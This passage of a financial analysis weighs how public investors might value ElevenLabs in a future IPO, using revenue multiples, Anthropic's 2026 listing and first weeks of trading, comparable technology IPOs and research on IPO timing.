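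The sales figures neither confirm nor refute the company's view. Large organisations' share of revenue rose in the year to September 2026, even though the Illinois plaintiffs sued midway through it, so customers evidently did not leave in large numbers over the lawsuit. They may have chosen ElevenLabs for its safeguards or equally for its voices, and the company has not published evidence that would show which, such as the reasons customers gave for choosing it over a rival.

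## How public investors might price the company

ElevenLabs had estimated revenue of $505 million to $530 million in the year to November 2026. At 10 times revenue, a multiple that most listed software companies did not reach that summer, it would be worth about $5 billion. At about 40 times, the multiple at which Anthropic sold shares in its November IPO, it would be worth $20 billion to $21 billion. Its IPO price may therefore depend as much on which companies investors compare ElevenLabs with as on how much it grows before then.

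### From comparable companies to an offer price

Banks start with similar companies whose shares already trade. They divide each company's value by its revenue, often using forecast revenue for the coming year, and apply a similar multiple to the company going public.

Suppose ElevenLabs lists in early 2029 and keeps adding $29 million of ARR a month, its average since April 2026. Its revenue in 2029 would be about $1.6 billion, and a valuation of 20 times revenue would be $32 billion. Banks usually price new shares below their estimated value to reward investors for buying shares with no trading record. A 15% discount would leave $27.2 billion, or about $134 a share if ElevenLabs still had roughly 203 million shares.

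The banks then publish a price range and collect orders, which can move the final price outside the range. Anthropic had marketed its shares at $70 to $78, but *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) reports a final price of $83.

Some investors check such a price by working out the future profits needed to justify it. If they paid $33 billion for ElevenLabs in early 2029 and wanted to earn 12% a year for ten years, without dividends, the company would have to be worth about $102 billion in 2039. At 25 times profit, that valuation would require a profit of $4.1 billion. With a profit margin of 25%, the company would need revenue of $16.4 billion, which means growing by about 29% a year for a decade from $1.25 billion in 2028. Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect. For example, a margin of 20% would raise the revenue needed to more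 than $20 billion.

Nizar Tarhuni of the data company PitchBook doubts that many investors will accept sums like these for AI companies. His example, reported in *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), was a business with 80% of its present value in the years after the forecast ends. He made an exception for Anthropic because it is growing so fast at such a large scale that investors can rely more on its cash flows in the next two or three years.

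### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Reports of how much Anthropic raised on 19 November range from $81 billion to nearly $120 billion because they count different parts of the deal. Anthropic (2026) lists all the parts. Every buyer paid $83 a share.

| Part of the deal | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering to the public | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
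| **Base offering and private sale** | **1,293 million** | **$107.3 billion** |
| Extra shares that the banks had the option to buy | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **Everything** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

Stanciuc uses the $107.3 billion figure. The base offering is the best measure of what ordinary investors were willing to buy at the start. The private buyers included Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which do business with AI companies and may have had other reasons to invest.

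Anthropic's share price then rose and fell substantially. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that at $82.78 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 40 times its sales over the past twelve months. The other multiples in the table follow from that one.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer | Multiple of trailing revenue |
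|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | | About 40 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | About 54 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | About 47 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | About 40 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | About 36 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | About 58 |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the closing price on 24 November, and *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the recovery, gives the last two prices. At the lowest multiple, ElevenLabs' estimated revenue implies a valuation of $18 billion to $19 billion, and at the highest, $29 billion to $31 billion. Little about Anthropic's business can have changed as much as its multiple did in those eight days.

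The swings happened partly because few shares were available. The public offering covered only about 6% of the company, and 快科技 lists the small number of freely traded shares as one cause. ElevenLabs could have the same problem if it sold 5% of its shares. The wider market was also falling when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

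Analysts' valuations of Anthropic varied almost as widely as the market's. *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the shares at $92 but thought they could be worth $188 if things went well. Anthropic would have raised about $15.6 billion more in the public offering if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price. The offering price looked far too low for one trading session, fair the following week, and too low again by December.

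According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), six of Anthropic's private backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected the company to list in October at $2 trillion, or 43 times its last disclosed revenue. It listed a month later than that, at about a quarter less. The backers' multiple implies revenue of about $47 billion, but sales over the twelve months to November were about $38 billion, so the disclosed figure was probably annualized. A $2 trillion valuation would have been about 53 times those twelve-month sales.

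Anthropic is an awkward comparison for ElevenLabs. It grew its revenue twelvefold in 2025 and lost $42 billion that year, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). ElevenLabs has grown much more slowly but may be making a profit. Investors who paid 40 times revenue for Anthropic's growth might pay a lower multiple for ElevenLabs.

### Other large listings, and some nearer ElevenLabs' size

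SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and its shares fell below the offer price after about a month. On the day Anthropic listed, SpaceX shares were 14% below their first-day close (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*).

Phillips also examined six of the biggest technology IPOs since 2012. Six months after listing, Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were trading below their first-day closing prices, and only the chip designer Arm was above. Three of the six lost more than half their value within a year. Six companies are too few to prove a rule, and funds that bought at the offer price did better than these figures suggest. But the results are a reason not to assume that a strong first-day price will last.

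Three smaller companies are closer to ElevenLabs in size or business. CoreWeave rents computing power to AI companies, Figma makes design software, and MiniMax is a Shanghai AI company whose products include speech models.

| Company and listing | Value at the offer price | Revenue | Multiple | First day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, New York, March 2025 | About $23 billion | $1.9 billion in 2024 | About 12 | Unchanged |
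| Figma, New York, July 2025 | About $19 billion | $821 million in the year to March 2025 | About 24 | +250% |
| MiniMax, Hong Kong, January 2026 | About $6.5 billion | $79 million in 2025 | About 80 | +109% |

CoreWeave had to price its IPO below the planned range. It needs enormous sums for chips and data centres, so each dollar of its revenue is worth less to shareholders than a dollar of a software company's revenue. MiniMax's multiple is high partly because its revenue was so small.

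Figma is the most useful comparison of the three because its value at listing was close to ElevenLabs' current valuation and it sells software to both individuals and large companies. Investors paid 24 times revenue at the offer price and more than 80 times by the end of the first day, but by late November 2025 the shares had fallen about two-thirds from that close.

Heavy demand before a listing does little to protect the share price afterwards. *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a South Korean AI infrastructure company whose shares slumped when trading opened. Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have reason to ask for more shares than they want, so orders for 400 times the available shares can overstate real demand. This matters for ElevenLabs if it hopes enthusiastic Polish savers would support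 its share price in Warsaw.

### What $33 billion would require by the end of 2028

The revenue ElevenLabs needs to justify a $33 billion valuation depends on the multiple investors apply. The table shows how fast it must grow from $700 million of ARR in November 2026 to pass two tests. For the easier test, ARR only has to reach the required amount by the end of 2028. The harder test uses actual revenue for 2028 instead, and assumes that ARR grows at a constant percentage rate.

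| Multiple | Revenue needed | Yearly growth, measured by ARR | Yearly growth, measured by 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.3 billion | 110% | 160% |
| 20 | $1.65 billion | 51% | 71% |
| 30 | $1.1 billion | 24% | 33% |

Earning $1.65 billion in revenue during 2028 is the harder but fairer test, because multiples for listed companies are normally based on trailing or forecast revenue. To meet it, ElevenLabs would need ARR of about $2.1 billion by the end of the year.

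To pass even the easier test at a multiple of 10, ElevenLabs would have to add about $104 million of ARR a month, three to four times its average since April. That seems unachievable without a much larger product. At a multiple of 20, it would need to add $38 million a month, roughly its pace in early 2026. At 30, it could slow to $16 million a month and still pass.

If ElevenLabs keeps adding $29 million of ARR a month, its ARR will be about $1.4 billion at the end of 2028 and its revenue for the year about $1.25 billion. A valuation of $33 billion would then be 26 times trailing revenue, 23 times ARR and 21 times forecast revenue for 2029. A bank could correctly describe the shares as costing 21 times revenue while a sceptical investor says 26, because they would be using revenue from different years.

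### Which multiples listed companies support

Blossom Street Ventures' *SaaS Multiples Index* tracks the revenue multiples of 74 listed software companies. On 21 August 2026, more than half traded at under 10 times trailing revenue. The last column below applies some of the multiples to ElevenLabs' possible 2028 revenue of $1.25 billion.

| Company | Multiple in August | Revenue growth | ElevenLabs at the same multiple |
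|---|---|---|---|
| Five9 (call-centre software) | 2.2 | 10% | $2.8 billion |
| Twilio (software for calls and messages) | 5.9 | 22% | $7.4 billion |
| Shopify (online shops) | 14.1 | 34% | $17.6 billion |
| Datadog (monitoring of computer systems) | 20.4 | 36% | $25.5 billion |
| Snowflake (data storage and analysis) | 22.9 | 34% | $28.6 billion |
| Cloudflare (internet infrastructure) | 41.3 | 36% | $51.6 billion |
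| Palantir (data analysis and AI) | 68.7 | 93% | $85.9 billion |

The index adds a company's debt to its market value and subtracts its cash, whereas ElevenLabs' valuations don't adjust for either. For a company worth $33 billion with a few hundred million dollars in cash, the difference is only a percent or two.

Five9 and Twilio sell to some of the same businesses as ElevenLabs' voice agents, but their low revenue multiples reflect slower growth. If ElevenLabs added $29 million of ARR a month, its revenue would grow by almost 40% in 2028, so Shopify, Datadog, Snowflake and Cloudflare are better comparisons. At the multiples of three of those four, ElevenLabs would be worth less than $33 billion. Companies with similar growth can still have very different multiples. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike grew by 26% and traded at 37.6 times revenue, while the office software maker monday.com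 grew by 22% and traded at 2.2 times.

These multiples are already out of date. Datadog lost more than a third of its value in the month before 11 November, according to *Datadog and Cloudflare Rise 5% as CoreWeave's Results Lift Software Stocks* (Moadel, 2026). If its August multiple fell by a third, it would be about 13.6, which would value ElevenLabs at $17 billion. Datadog's actual multiple could be higher, because its share price may have risen between August and October.

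A range of 15 to 25 times trailing revenue seems reasonable for a company of ElevenLabs' likely size and growth in 2028. At those multiples, it would be worth $19 billion to $31 billion, with the low end slightly below its September valuation and the high end slightly below the one under discussion for 2027. A valuation clearly above $33 billion would require faster growth, or investors as enthusiastic as those who bought Anthropic shares in December.

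### Doubts about returns and predictability

Dina reports that investors' doubts about the returns on AI spending have put AI companies under pressure to show that they can make money. Those doubts apply most to companies that build data centres or train the largest models. ElevenLabs spends far less on computing, so it could present itself as a company that earns money from AI without first needing hundreds of billions of dollars.

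Investors may not make that distinction in a panic. Anthropic fell with the rest of the technology market in November, and funds reducing their exposure to AI often sell whatever is easiest to sell. ElevenLabs' customers might also cut their AI budgets if voice agents save less money than they hoped.

Predictable revenue would help ElevenLabs. Ashley MacNeill, who took technology companies public at Morgan Stanley and now works for the investment firm Vista Equity Partners, told a Fortune conference that an IPO needs "predictability in the business model" above all. Jill Chase, a partner at Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG, replied in effect that AI changes too quickly for that and that public investors must adapt, Lichtenberg reports. CapitalG profits when public investors pay more for AI companies, so MacNeill's view is probably the safer guide to what those investors will ask for.

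Because ElevenLabs charges mostly by use, public investors will need more than a large ARR figure to reassure them. They will also want to know how much revenue its contracts guarantee and how much the customers who joined in 2026 spend two years later.

### Why companies tend to list at the same time

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked American technology listings since 1980. His figures in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) show how quickly the IPO market can open and close.

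| Year | Technology listings | Median price divided by trailing revenue | Median age in years | Share that were profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 370 | 26.5 | 4 | 14% |
| 2000 | 261 | 31.7 | 5 | 14% |
| 2002 | 20 | 2.9 | 9 | 40% |
| 2021 | 126 | 15.2 | 12 | 22% |
| 2022 | 6 | 5.6 | 15 | 33% |
| 2025 | 34 | 11.8 | 12 | 24% |

The simplest explanation is that owners sell when investors overpay. If so, investors who buy in a boom should do badly later, and there is some evidence that they do. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) reports that newly listed shares have often trailed the wider market over the long term.

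The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer an explanation in which no one has to make a mistake. Owners of a private company can choose when to list, so they wait until investors accept lower returns or expect higher profits. When conditions improve, many waiting companies list together. Prices that were reasonable at the time can later fall because conditions change again.

Companies also learn from each other. Anthropic had to publish accounts that investors could previously only guess at, and banks can now use its share price as a comparison for other AI companies. If ElevenLabs waits until 2028 or 2029, it will know how investors reacted to several years of such accounts. All three explanations are probably partly true, and under each, an owner who needs to sell in a bad year gets a poor price.

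ElevenLabs would be young for an IPO but not small. Companies that listed in 2025 had a median age of 12 and median revenue of $92.5 million. ElevenLabs will be six in 2028 and seven in 2029, and its revenue over the past year was more than five times that median. If its audited accounts also showed a profit, it would be among the minority of companies that are profitable when they list.

A $33 billion valuation looks high against Ritter's multiples, whose yearly median exceeded 20 times revenue only in 1999 and 2000. Popular companies can list well above the median, as Figma did, but a plan that needs 26 times revenue depends on investors paying an unusually high multiple.

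### Waiting or going early

Waiting would give ElevenLabs time to grow. If it added $29 million of ARR a month, its ARR would rise by 32% between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. It would also have another year of renewals to show investors, and the Illinois lawsuit might be over. But waiting would raise the company's value only if its valuation multiple fell by less than 24% over that year, and Datadog's shares fell by more than that in a month.

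Multiples also tend to fall as growth slows, even when the market is calm. If ElevenLabs adds the same amount of revenue each month, its percentage growth will decline every year, giving investors less reason to pay a high price. This is the best argument for listing early, since a company can get a higher multiple when its revenue is doubling each year than when it is growing at 30%.

Private funding makes it much easier for ElevenLabs to delay an IPO. While private investors are discussing a more generous price than most listed software companies get, the company would gain little from rushing to list at a lower one. Listing sooner would also expose it to quarterly scrutiny while it is still cutting its speech prices and building its agents business.

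That argument is weaker because private investors watch public prices. They pay high multiples because they expect to sell to public investors later, so both sources of money can become scarce at the same time. Venture funding for large private companies fell sharply in 2022, when only six technology companies listed. If ElevenLabs is still profitable, it could sit out such a period, but its early investors and staff might have to wait years to sell at a good price.

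Waiting until 2028 therefore looks sensible as long as private demand lasts, but growth alone is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. The more serious risk is that the IPO market will be open in 2027 or early 2028, when ElevenLabs has not yet started formal preparations and still needs most of a year to go public.
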